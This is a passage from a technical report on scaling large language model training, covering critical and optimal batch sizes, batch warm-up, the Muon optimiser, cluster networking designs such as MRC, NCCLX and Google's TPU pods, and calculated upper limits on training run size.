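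*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) trained about 400 models of up to 3.3 billion parameters and found nearly the same exponent, 0.462. The critical batch followed roughly one line for all model sizes when plotted against training data, but separate lines for different sizes when plotted against loss. The two groups used different text, learning-rate schedules and tuning, which makes their agreement fairly convincing within the range they tested. The rule also fits an older result for the language model BERT, which was trained on 85 billion tokens. It predicts a critical batch of about 12 million tokens, and the LAMB optimiser's developers had seen no further speed-up between 8 and 17 million.

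In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results for very large batches. They took checkpoints of the open OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch as the largest whose final loss stayed within 0.01 of that of the smaller ones. Over the course of training, it rose quickly from near zero, then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Model size again made little difference.

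The plateau may be partly due to the short test. At 17 million tokens per batch, 2 billion tokens is only about 120 steps, which gives the optimiser little time to adjust to the change. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give larger values. They measured the limit at single points in training, whereas the other two groups measured it over whole runs. They are unsure whether their growth curve is compatible with the power law.

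In one study, the gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while language models are usually trained with Adam. Gradient noise explains why useful batch size has a limit, but measuring it is not a reliable way to find that limit.

### The best batch for a fixed amount of data

According to the trade-off equation, the smallest batch always learns most from each token. In practice, very small batches do slightly worse. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, allows for this with the formula

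loss = c₀ + c₁ ÷ N^α + c₂ ÷ M^β + c₃ ÷ K^γ

where N is the number of parameters, M the tokens per batch and K the number of steps. For a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the best compromise is a batch of 0.667 × (training tokens)^0.566, whatever the model's size. The fit is imperfect, since on one of the two datasets it implies that a perfect model could predict text with almost no error.

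The next table applies several published rules to training runs of two lengths. Training at the critical batch size doubles the data needed, while the best batch size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data.

| Rule | 100 billion training tokens | 40 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Critical batch, Bergsma and colleagues | 12 million | 186 million |
| Critical batch, Zhang and colleagues, converted | 17 million | 283 million |
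| Best batch, Bergsma and colleagues | 1.0 million | 10 million |
| Best batch, Schaipp | 1.1 million | 33 million |
| Best batch, DeepSeek's rule as converted by Schaipp | 3.2 million | 196 million |

Estimates of the best batch size from the different rules vary by a factor of three at 100 billion tokens and by a factor of nearly 20 at 40 trillion, because small differences in the rules' exponents have a larger effect as the number of tokens grows.

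Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, dispute the trade-off equation. Many labs now hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of a run. With a constant rate, small batches needed less data than large ones to reach a high loss but more to reach a low loss. This would benefit large clusters. However, they used the same learning rate for every batch size, and a rate too high for small batches could produce the same result.

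### Starting small and growing

If the useful batch grows during training, a run can start with a small batch and enlarge it later. Merrill and colleagues tested this batch warm-up on a 1-billion-parameter model. They began with a batch of 4 million tokens and doubled it after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, raising the learning rate by √2 each time. The table gives the loss after a final stage that lowered the learning rate to zero.

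| Batch | Final loss | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens throughout | 2.5486 | – |
| 4, then 8, then 17 million | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 17 million throughout | 2.5506 | 75% |

The differences in loss are small, and each row comes from a single run. Warm-up did slightly worse than the small batch on question-answering tasks. Using the large batch throughout raised the loss by only 0.002 over the small batch, so a team that wants to finish training sooner might prefer it.

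*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) found that the best batch size schedule depends on how the learning rate changes during training. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a constant batch size is optimal. If it stays constant for 80 per cent of the steps and then falls, the paper's formula triples the batch size over the constant phase. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the paper's schedules improved compute efficiency by 6 to 15 per cent.

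Frontier developers already use batch-size warm-up. According to their technical reports, Meta raised the batch size from 4 to 16 million tokens while training Llama 3, and DeepSeek raised it from about 13 to 63 million while training V3. While the batch is small, a very large cluster must either run short, inefficient steps or leave some replicas idle. This need not waste much of a long run. DeepSeek-V3 reached its full batch size after 469 billion of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3 per cent.

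### Muon and larger batches

The choice of optimiser may also raise the limit. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the usual form of Adam, to reach a given loss. It also reports that Muon's token savings over AdamW grew with the batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) makes the weaker claim that these savings did not shrink as the batch grew.

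According to the trade-off equation, if the ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's stays constant as the batch grows, Muon needs less data but has the same critical batch. Muon has a larger critical batch only if that ratio rises. The evidence that Muon saves data is therefore stronger than the evidence that it tolerates larger batches. Results from small image models are also mixed. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that Muon coped better with large batches in one test, but that the batch size that minimised its gradient computations was smaller than AdamW's.

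The rest of the training recipe may matter as much. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss by less than 0.004 in a run of 10.4 billion tokens. In a run of similar length, Bergsma and colleagues' loss with a batch of 2 million tokens was about 0.03 above their best. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

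### 74 million tokens or 221 million

The rules depend on the length of the run, which Salpekar and colleagues do not give. A common guideline for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, or 40 trillion tokens for a model with 2 trillion parameters. The estimates below compare each batch with the minimum data. The speed-up assumes that each step takes the same time when the number of chips and the batch size both triple.

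| Critical batch | Extra data at 74 million | Extra data at 221 million | Speed-up from three times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 million (Bergsma and colleagues) | 40% | 119% | 1.9 |
| 283 million (Zhang and colleagues) | 26% | 78% | 2.1 |

Tripling the batch would thus make the run about twice as fast, at a cost of 40 to 60 per cent more accelerator-hours.

Keeping the batch at 74 million looks better. In the illustrative layout from the previous section, going from 12 replicas to 36 would raise idle time from 4 to 11 per cent of each step with interleaving. Training would be about 2.8 times as fast, or 2.4 times without interleaving. With interleaving, the larger batch would be better only if about 3.5 to 5 seconds of the original 20-second step went on work that does not shrink with the batch, such as optimiser updates and network delays. For GB200s, whose original step would take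 8 seconds, the threshold is about 1.4 to 2 seconds. Training that synchronises less often could avoid some of these delays.

All these estimates extrapolate far beyond the runs they are based on. A run of 40 trillion tokens would be nearly 300 times as long as the longest on which Bergsma and colleagues compared several batch sizes (about 140 billion tokens), and about 1,600 times as long as the longest by Zhang and colleagues (about 25 billion). The models were also at least 600 times smaller than one with 2 trillion parameters. Zhang and colleagues measured only a weak effect of model size, but it would still roughly double the critical batch if it continued from 302 million parameters to 2 trillion.

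Merrill and colleagues used checkpoints much closer in training length, up to about 2 trillion tokens, but tried no batch above 34 million tokens. If their plateau of 17 million holds for larger models and longer runs, a batch of 74 million tokens is more than four times the largest that can be used without a noticeable loss, and one of 221 million is 13 times the largest.

DeepSeek-V3 is the most reassuring case for the smaller batch, because it became a strong model with 63 million tokens per step. However, it might have learned faster from the same data with fewer tokens per step. A batch of 221 million tokens would be 3.5 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

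A team can also use more replicas by training a smaller model for longer, because more training data raises the critical batch. Bergsma and colleagues found that when both used large batches, a model with 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter gave better results for its compute and training time than one with 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This works only if the team has enough good text.

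### Recognising a batch that is too large

An oversized batch does not lower MFU, because MFU measures arithmetic rather than learning. It may even raise MFU by keeping the pipelines fuller, but it makes the loss worse. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on the same 12 billion tokens with different batch sizes.

| Tokens per batch | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2.563 |
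| 2.1 million | 2.592 |
| 4.1 million | 2.637 |
| 8.3 million | 2.733 |
| 16.5 million | 2.891 |

All five runs needed the same arithmetic, so a monitoring screen could show the same MFU for each. A planner can account for the extra data that larger batches need by dividing MFU by the data multiple. Bergsma and colleagues' estimate implies that 45 per cent MFU at 221 million tokens per step produces as much learning as 21 per cent would with very small batches. At 74 million tokens per step, it is equivalent to 32 per cent.

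To spot the problem during a run, engineers should plot loss against tokens, not steps, and compare it with the curve predicted from smaller runs. If the loss is too high, they can continue from one checkpoint with both the current batch and half of it, adjusting the learning rate, and compare the losses after equal numbers of tokens. The 2 billion tokens that Merrill and colleagues used would be only nine steps at 221 million tokens per batch, so the test has to be longer. On 294,912 GB200s at 45 per cent MFU, 1,000 steps of that size would take a little over two hours. A clearly lower loss from the smaller batch would suggest that the current batch is too large, although a badly tuned learning rate or weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) can produce the same result.

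## The network that connects the accelerators

Every training step involves thousands of exchanges of data within each replica and ends with a larger exchange of gradients among the replicas. The time these exchanges take depends on the network's bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) and its latency (the delay before the data starts to arrive).

### From rack to building

The fastest links are inside the rack. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has 14.4 Tb/s (trillion bits per second) of links to the other 71 GPUs and an 800 Gb/s network card for traffic outside the rack, according to *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024). In each direction, that is about 900 GB per second inside the rack and 100 GB per second outside it.

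Beyond the rack, data passes through tiers of Ethernet switches. In Meta's cluster for more than 100,000 GPUs, one tier joins the GPUs in a rack, a second joins the racks in a zone, and a third joins the zones in a building. Direct links connect the third-tier switches of neighbouring buildings. Si and colleagues report how latency grows with distance only as multiples of the latency within a rack. The times in the table therefore assume 5 microseconds within a rack, about what Araujo and colleagues measured between two machines on the same first-tier switches in a different network.

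| Location of the two GPUs | Switches on the path | Latency, relative | Latency, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | 1 | 5 µs |
| Same zone, different racks | 3 | 7 | 35 µs |
| Same building, different zones | 5 | 15 | 75 µs |
| Different buildings | 6 | 30 | 150 µs |

Meta also provides less bandwidth between zones and between buildings than the GPUs could use. The ratio is 1:2.8, so if every GPU in a zone sent data to other zones at once, each would get about 36 per cent of its network card's speed. The ratio was 1:7 in the network used to train Llama 3.

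### The cost of exchanging gradients

Summing gradients over a group of workers is an all-reduce, and Meta's replicas do it in the two-trip ring described earlier. With N workers that have S bytes of gradients each, a trip takes N − 1 successive transfers of S ÷ N bytes. If each link has bandwidth B and latency α, the whole exchange takes

time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × S ÷ B + 2 × (N − 1) × α

The first term, for bandwidth, hardly changes as the ring grows. The second, for latency, grows in proportion to the ring.

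With 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs and a model of 2 trillion parameters, each GPU has about 0.49 GB of 16-bit gradients to exchange. At 43 GB per second, near the middle of the range that Salpekar and colleagues measured at Meta, moving the data takes 21 milliseconds. The 22 transfers add about 3 milliseconds of latency if each adds 150 microseconds. The total is about 0.1 per cent of a 20-second step, even if the exchange does not overlap with the backward pass.

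Average bandwidth between replicas therefore does not limit such a run. If all the GPUs sent data between zones at once and each got only 36 per cent of a 400 Gb/s network card's bandwidth, the exchange would still take 50 milliseconds. With 36 replicas, the ring needs 70 transfers and the exchange takes about 33 milliseconds, just over 1 per cent of the shortest step considered earlier, in which GB200s process 74 million tokens in under 3 seconds.

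A ring works here because it has few members. A single ring through all 294,912 accelerators would need almost 590,000 successive transfers. At 150 microseconds each, latency alone would add up to 88 seconds. For other large exchanges, Si and colleagues use methods in which the distance between each GPU and its partner doubles or halves every round. For the same number of accelerators, these methods need about 38 rounds, or 6 milliseconds of latency.

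Latency matters much more inside a replica because GPUs exchange data frequently. The illustrative layout used earlier has tensor groups of eight GPUs and 16 pipeline stages. If the model has 128 layers, each GPU works on eight of them and processes 94 texts per step. Its tensor group combines results four times per layer for each text, or about 3,000 times per step, and each combination takes 14 transfers around a ring. At 5 microseconds per transfer, latency adds 0.2 seconds to the step. If the group were spread over several buildings, latency would add more than 6 seconds.

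### Slow transfers and colliding flows

A synchronous step has to wait for its slowest transfer, so training can be slow even on a network with a low average delay. Engineers call the delay of the slowest few transfers tail latency. As with slow chips, a larger run is more likely to have at least one long delay in any given step. Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026) write in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* that the 100th percentile, meaning the slowest transfer, strongly determines the speed of large synchronous jobs.

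Transfers are often slow because several flows collide on the same link. Most AI clusters use RoCE, a protocol that lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory over Ethernet. RoCE sends all the packets of a connection along one path, which the switches choose by a fixed calculation on the addresses. The choice is effectively random, so some links get several heavy flows while others get none. If 32 flows leave a switch with 32 uplinks, about a third of the uplinks will typically be idle and the busiest will carry three or four flows, each at a third or a quarter of full speed.

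Gherghescu and colleagues simulated 8,192 machines exchanging data between pipeline stages over such a network. The transfers could have finished in about 1 millisecond but took 9 with RoCE. A newer congestion control method that still used one path per connection reduced this to 7 milliseconds. Spreading each transfer over all the paths brought the time within 5 per cent of the ideal.

RoCE's way of avoiding lost packets makes congestion spread. When a switch's queue fills, the switch signals its neighbours to pause, which also stops packets bound for machines that are not busy. Araujo and colleagues tested this by having seven servers send to one while another connection ran to an idle server in the same rack. *From Transport to Collectives* (Jose, 2026) reports that this unrelated connection ran at 55 Gb/s on a 400 Gb/s link.

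### Eight planes and two tiers of switches

OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies designed the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol to avoid these problems, and OpenAI and Microsoft built networks for it. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that MRC runs on all of the company's largest GB200 supercomputers, including the one in Abilene, Texas.

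In this design, engineers treat an 800 Gb/s network card as eight 100 Gb/s ports and connect each port to a different network, called a plane. The eight planes work in parallel, so the card keeps its full speed.

Slower ports allow a much larger network because each switch can have more of them. A switch with a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s can have 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 at 100 Gb/s. To keep full bandwidth throughout the network, a first-tier switch uses half of its p ports for network cards and half for links upwards. A switch in the top tier uses all p ports for links downwards. In a two-tier network, each top switch can therefore reach p first-tier switches with p ÷ 2 cards each. A middle tier multiplies this by another p ÷ 2:

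largest two-tier network = p² ÷ 2

largest three-tier network = p³ ÷ 4

Three tiers of 64-port switches connect 65,536 GPUs, while two tiers of 512-port switches connect 131,072. The switch totals in the table follow from Jose's numbers for each tier.

| | Three tiers, 800 Gb/s | Two tiers, eight 100 Gb/s planes |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches per 1,000 GPUs | 78 | 47 |
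| Most switches on a path | 5 | 3 |
| GPUs that share a first-tier switch | 32 | 256 |
| Capacity a machine loses if one link between the lower two tiers fails | 3% | 0.4% |

Two tiers of these switches cannot connect all 294,912 GPUs in the hypothetical run. Even if each first-tier switch used 511 of its 512 ports for GPUs and only one for a link upwards, the network could connect just under 262,000 GPUs.

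A third tier in each plane would raise the limit to more than 33 million GPUs, but data would pass through up to five switches again. Switches with twice the capacity would have 1,024 ports, enough to connect 524,288 GPUs in two tiers.

Another option is to build a separate network, called a rail, for the GPUs in each rack position. Gherghescu and colleagues suggest this for sites of 800,000 GPUs. The hypothetical run would fill 4,096 racks of 72, so each of the 72 rails would connect 4,096 GPUs, and two tiers with two 400 Gb/s planes can handle up to 8,192. But GPUs in different positions in different racks could communicate only through the fast links inside one of the racks, which makes it harder to replace a failed GPU with a spare.

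For a run already divided into replicas, the simplest solution is probably three two-tier networks of 12 replicas each, with only gradients passing between the networks. If the ring went through all 12 replicas in one network before moving to the next, only one replica per network would send data out, so the links between networks would need about a twelfth of the capacity inside each network. Araujo and colleagues already use an extension of their routing method to send data between clusters.

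### Packet spraying and source routing

A network with eight planes would be slow if each connection could use only one path. MRC therefore gives each connection a list of typically 128 to 256 paths, divided equally among the planes, and sends successive packets along different ones, a technique called packet spraying. Packets arrive out of order, but each carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can store the data immediately.

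The sender adjusts the list as conditions change. When a queue grows, a switch marks passing packets, the receiver reports the marks, and the sender avoids that path for a while. If a packet is lost, the sender stops using its path, resends the packet on another path, and later probes the old one to see if it works again. RoCE, by contrast, resends the lost packet and everything after it.

Packets can also be lost when too many machines send to the same destination. An overloaded switch then cuts off a packet's data and forwards only the header. The receiver requests the data again, and the sender does not treat the path as broken.

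OpenAI and Microsoft also turned off the software that switches normally use to work out routes among themselves. OpenAI estimates that a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to settle after a failure, while MRC moves traffic within microseconds. If this software and MRC were both active, the switches would later change the routes and upset the balance MRC had just restored.

With source routing, the sender writes the sequence of switches into the packet's destination address. Each switch removes its own identifier and looks up the next one in a table that never changes, so engineers know which path every packet took. Monitoring software on each machine sends probes to the switches and back, and together they test every link once per millisecond. If the probes to first-tier switches return but some probes to second-tier switches do not, the fault is between the tiers.

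### MRC in production

The best evidence for MRC comes from OpenAI's own training jobs. Links between the two tiers flapped, or failed briefly, several times a minute during training. OpenAI found that this had no measurable effect on its synchronous pre-training jobs and gave repairs a low priority.

Araujo and colleagues describe the start of a job on 75,000 GPUs in which the senders had no list of broken paths. The senders lost fewer than five packets per connection in the first minute. Within a couple of minutes, losses fell below one packet per second for each network card, or one packet in 25 million at full speed. A job of this size has to start slowly anyway to avoid destabilising the power grid.

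Second-tier switches needed rebooting four times during a 75,000-GPU job. In one case, a switch stopped forwarding packets but still appeared to be up. About a quarter of connections lost a total of around 580,000 packets, and throughput dipped until the senders stopped using the affected paths. The reboot itself had no effect on the job.

Links between network cards and first-tier switches matter more, because each card has only four or eight of them. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical component interrupted four such links, three of them on machines in the job. Throughput fell by about 25 per cent for a minute and then recovered. If this happened once an hour, the job would lose 0.4 per cent of its output. On 294,912 GPUs, with nearly six times as many parts that could fail, the loss would be about 2.5 per cent. Araujo and colleagues say such faults are rarer than single-link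 flaps but don't give a rate. MRC can't maintain a connection if the optical component on the network card fails, because all the card's ports go down together.

No large cluster has run the same job with both RoCE and MRC, so the direct comparisons come from small test systems. On 64 GPUs, RoCE with one connection generally reached half the possible speed in an all-reduce. Spreading the data over 16 connections helped, but a single MRC connection was still faster. When the engineers made the cards drop 0.1 per cent of packets at random, large all-reduces hardly slowed down over MRC but performed poorly over RoCE. The tests show that MRC fixes a real fault, but it remains uncertain how much a whole training run would gain, because much of the communication overlaps with calculation.

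### Faster communication software at Meta

Meta kept RoCE and rewrote the software that carries out collectives. The standard library, Nvidia's NCCL, copies data into a buffer, then sends it in small pieces, which are 128 to 512 KB for transfers between pipeline stages. A link with 75 microseconds of latency needs about 3.4 MB in transit to sustain 45 GB per second, so sending small pieces can leave it partly idle. The copying also uses GPU processing units that could be doing the model's arithmetic.

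Meta's replacement, NCCLX, sends data directly from the memory where the model stored it. It limits how much data can be in transit at once and sets a higher limit for more distant GPUs, which fills long links without overfilling the switches' queues. Transfers between pipeline stages were 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast as with NCCL's copying method. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12 per cent. In a run on 294,912 accelerators, that best case would be equivalent to adding about 40,000 more.

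With NCCLX, Meta also cut the memory used for communication almost in half. NCCL had used about 10 GB of each H100's 80 GB in early Llama 4 experiments.

The gain in start-up time is larger. Before training begins, all GPUs have to find one another and set up connections. With NCCL this took more than four minutes on 96,000 GPUs, and Meta made it up to 11 times as fast. One cause of delay was that the GPUs had to contact a central server. At 100,000 GPUs, the last in line would wait about 100 seconds. Another step, working out the layout of the network, took 10 seconds at 48,000 GPUs. That time grew with the square of the number of GPUs, so it would exceed six minutes at 294,912. Meta changed the calculation so that its time grows only in proportion to the number of GPUs. These savings apply again every time a failure forces the whole job to restart.

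### Google's optically switched pods

Google instead links each TPU directly to six neighbours in its pod, forming a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up, called a 3D torus. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip, is grouped in pods of 9,600 and has twice the chip-to-chip bandwidth of the previous generation, Ironwood. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives Ironwood six links, each carrying 100 GB per second in each direction. TPU 8t should therefore have about 1,200 GB per second per chip in each direction, more than a GB200 has inside its rack.

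The building block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips with electrical wiring. According to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026), Google has used such cubes from TPU v4 to TPU 8t. Each cube's six faces have 96 optical links in total, which lead to 48 optical circuit switches with tiny mirrors that steer light from one fibre to another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is too slow to direct individual packets, so Google uses them to set up the grid for a job and to replace a cube that contains a broken part. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each with 16 cubes to spare.

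A replica of 8,192 chips fits inside one TPU 8t pod, with 22 cubes left over, so all its frequent traffic could stay on the fast links. A GB200 replica of that size, by contrast, has to spread over more than 100 racks.

The torus is much less suited to traffic between distant chips, because a packet may have to travel halfway round each of the three dimensions. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. If a TPU 8t pod were arranged as 20 × 20 × 24, the longest route would take 32 hops.

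Distant traffic also gets less bandwidth. The links between the two halves of an Ironwood pod carry 76,800 GB per second, so if every chip in one half sent data to the other, each would get about 17 GB per second. TPU 8t should roughly double this, but a GB200 could send 100 GB per second across a network with full bandwidth. Expert parallelism, which uses all-to-all exchanges, therefore works best on a torus when its groups are compact. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google dropped the torus in TPU 8i, its chip for running finished models, because of this kind of traffic. Data can cross a TPU 8i pod of 1,024 chips in at most seven hops.

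Google connects its pods with nearly the same design as OpenAI's. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a network with two tiers of switches and several independent planes that links 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods. The total bandwidth between the two halves of this network is 47 million Gb/s, which is 350 or 700 Gb/s per chip, depending on whether Google counts both directions. With one replica per pod, a run of 36 replicas would need three such networks and links between them, much like the GB200 version.

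Google Cloud promises "near-linear scaling" for up to a million TPU 8t chips in one logical cluster, but the claim comes without measurements from a training job of that size.

### Recognising a network-bound run

The clearest sign that the network is slowing a run is exposed communication, the time a chip spends idle while it waits for data. Gherghescu and colleagues calculated it for hypothetical models with about 100 trillion parameters on GB200s. With 800 Gb/s network cards and a perfect network, it took up 5 per cent of each step for a dense model and 20 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model. With 100 Gb/s cards, these shares rose to between 55 and 85 per cent. Speeds above 400 Gb/s did not help the dense model, but 1,600 Gb/s brought the mixture-of-experts model below 5 per cent. A planner should therefore estimate exposed communication for the particular model before paying for faster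 links.

A long wait in a profile can come from a late chip as well as a slow network. An all-reduce cannot finish until every chip has joined, so one late chip makes the communication look slow on all the others. To tell the causes apart, engineers need to compare when each chip started. Meta's software records this with synchronised clocks and measures how fast each GPU sends data. If the chips all start together and all send slowly, the network is the likely cause, but if only one sends slowly, its network card or cable is probably at fault.

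Average link load can hide congestion. Siman-Tov and Singh show that training traffic can arrive at a link's full speed in bursts of less than a millisecond. A link that is full for one millisecond in every ten and idle otherwise has an average load of only 10 per cent, although transfers may queue during each burst.

Engineers can also time a few steps with one kind of exchange switched off, then discard those steps by returning to the last checkpoint. If skipping the gradient exchange between replicas saves only 20 milliseconds of a 20-second step, faster links between replicas would be a waste of money.

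## The calculated upper limit on run size

Memory, batch size and the network each limit how many accelerators can share a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits in a theoretical model, because testing them directly would take millions of GPUs. They calculated that if a run must finish in three months, efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, and beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs no number of chips could finish in time.

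### The model's assumptions

The simulated clusters consist of eight-GPU servers with V100s, A100s or H100s, three generations of Nvidia chips. InfiniBand, a type of network, connects the servers. The simulated GPUs never fail, and they calculate and communicate at constant speeds.

The neural network is a stack of blocks, each with two weight matrices. It leaves out some smaller parts of a real language model, such as the comparison of tokens in attention. In the sparse version, each token goes to one of E experts in every block, and all experts receive equal numbers of tokens.

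Simple rules determine how a run changes as its compute T grows. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, with a batch of

tokens per batch = 2²² × √E × (T ÷ (3 × 10²³))^(1/6)

For a dense model, E is 1. The exponent of 1/6 rests on the idea that the useful batch grows as the loss approaches its lowest possible value. The rule for depth draws on a trend in the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022:

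layers = 3.67 × (parameters ÷ 10⁶)^0.27

For each cluster size, a program searches for the fastest way to combine data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. It then finds the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months.

### Why a larger run leaves each chip less work

Training a dense model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs. A model ten times as large needs a hundred times the compute and, if the run time is fixed, a hundred times as many chips. But one step on a batch of B tokens takes 6 × N × B FLOPs, which grows only tenfold if the batch size stays the same, so each chip has a tenth as much work per step.

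Larger batches partly offset this. The table applies the rules to the hypothetical run of 294,912 GB200s and to a run at the calculated limit. Both runs train a dense model for 90 days, with useful computation at 40 per cent of the hardware's peak.

| | Hypothetical run | Run at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs |
| Parameters | 4.4 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Training tokens | 88 trillion | 260 trillion |
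| Tokens per batch | 19 million | 27 million |
| Time per step | 1.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| GB200s | 295,000 | 2.6 million |

At the limit, nearly nine times as many chips share a step that contains only about four times as much arithmetic.

To find how many chips can stay busy, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the work as finely as possible. For a dense model with L blocks, each block is its own pipeline stage. A zero-bubble schedule needs about 2L micro-batches to keep these stages busy, so if each chip multiplies n tokens at a time, the batch can supply B ÷ (2L × n) pipelines. Each weight matrix contains N ÷ 2L numbers. Cutting it into squares with sides of w numbers gives N ÷ (2L × w²) pieces, one for each chip. The product of stages, pipelines and pieces is

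busy chips = B × N ÷ (4 × L × w² × n)

Smaller values of w and n would keep more chips busy, but the network, the memory and latency all set minimums.

### When the network, memory or latency takes over

Let C be the number of multiplications, each with an addition, that a chip can do per second. This is half its FLOP/s.

For every n tokens, the chip does 6 × w² × n of these operations in the forward and backward passes, and receives about 8 × w × n numbers from the chips that hold other pieces of the same matrices. Halving w halves the traffic but cuts the arithmetic to a quarter, so below some size the chip waits for the network. The two take equal time when

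w = 4 × C ÷ (3 × network bandwidth)

The chip also keeps a running total of the gradients in its memory. For every n tokens, it has to read and write all w² of these totals, while the calculation that updates them takes w² × n operations. Memory therefore becomes the limit when n falls below

n = C ÷ memory bandwidth

Both bandwidths are in numbers per second, in one direction.

Even a tiny calculation takes time to start, and its result takes time to reach the next chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. They allow 9 microseconds in total, including the network.

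The shortest efficient multiplication, τ, thus lasts w² × n ÷ C or 9 microseconds, whichever is longer. In a run of duration t, the busy chips can deliver 2 × C × t FLOPs each. Setting their total equal to 120N² gives

largest efficient run = (B × t ÷ (L × τ))² ÷ 480

For the bandwidth estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each eight-GPU server as one large chip, because the links between servers are the main bottleneck. For an H100 server, w must be about 26,400 and n about 591, so τ is about 104 microseconds. With 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. If latency were the only limit, τ would be 9 microseconds and the result would be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs.

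Substituting the expressions for w and n shows that the bandwidth limit depends strongly on the ratio of network bandwidth to arithmetic speed. Doubling only the network bandwidth raises the limit 16-fold, while doubling only the arithmetic speed cuts it to one-sixteenth. This is why the H100 has a slightly lower limit than the A100, although it calculates about three times as fast.

### The fall in utilisation and the latency wall

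The full simulation lets batch size and depth grow with compute. The next table gives the compute at which MFU falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware | Dense models, FLOPs | Sparse models, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, fast links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
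| H100, with both changes | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Runs can still grow beyond these points, but less efficiently. Where bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation might fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of GPUs. Eight times as many GPUs would then run at half the utilisation and do four times as much work.

Latency sets a harder limit. In each step, the data has to pass through two multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back, which takes at least 4 × L × 9 microseconds. Training takes 20N ÷ B steps, so all of them fit into the time t only if

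N ≤ B × t ÷ (80 × L × 9 microseconds)

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates the upper limit for a model with 120 blocks, a batch of 4 million tokens and a three-month run. The largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs to train. Each step would last about 4 milliseconds, and extra chips could not shorten it.

Other authors still cite both limits unchanged. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) describes the wall as the point where a step becomes shorter than the network latency between nodes. That description is too simple, because a step at the wall consists of about 480 consecutive delays.

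### What would move the limits

Batch size and depth strongly affect the limit because the formula squares B ÷ L. Doubling the batch or halving the number of layers allows four times as much compute. With an early version of the batch rule by Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI found that utilisation would not fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. Using a steeper rule from DeepSeek raised that figure to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic.

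The depth trend gives about 95 layers for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 96, and about 300 for one with 13 trillion parameters. The trend describes the models Hoffmann and colleagues built, and they did not test whether other depths would work as well. If a model with fewer, wider layers learned equally well, the limit would be higher, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on this.

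Sparsity has two opposing effects on the limit. In the formula, the thinner matrix products of sparse models divide the limit by E. The assumed growth of the batch with √E exactly cancels this reduction, so sparse models have a higher limit than dense ones only if their useful batch grows faster than that. In the simulation, the limit on H100s is 3.5 times as high for sparse models as for dense ones. However, the simulation leaves out the extra communication that models like DeepSeek-V3 need because they send each token to several experts.

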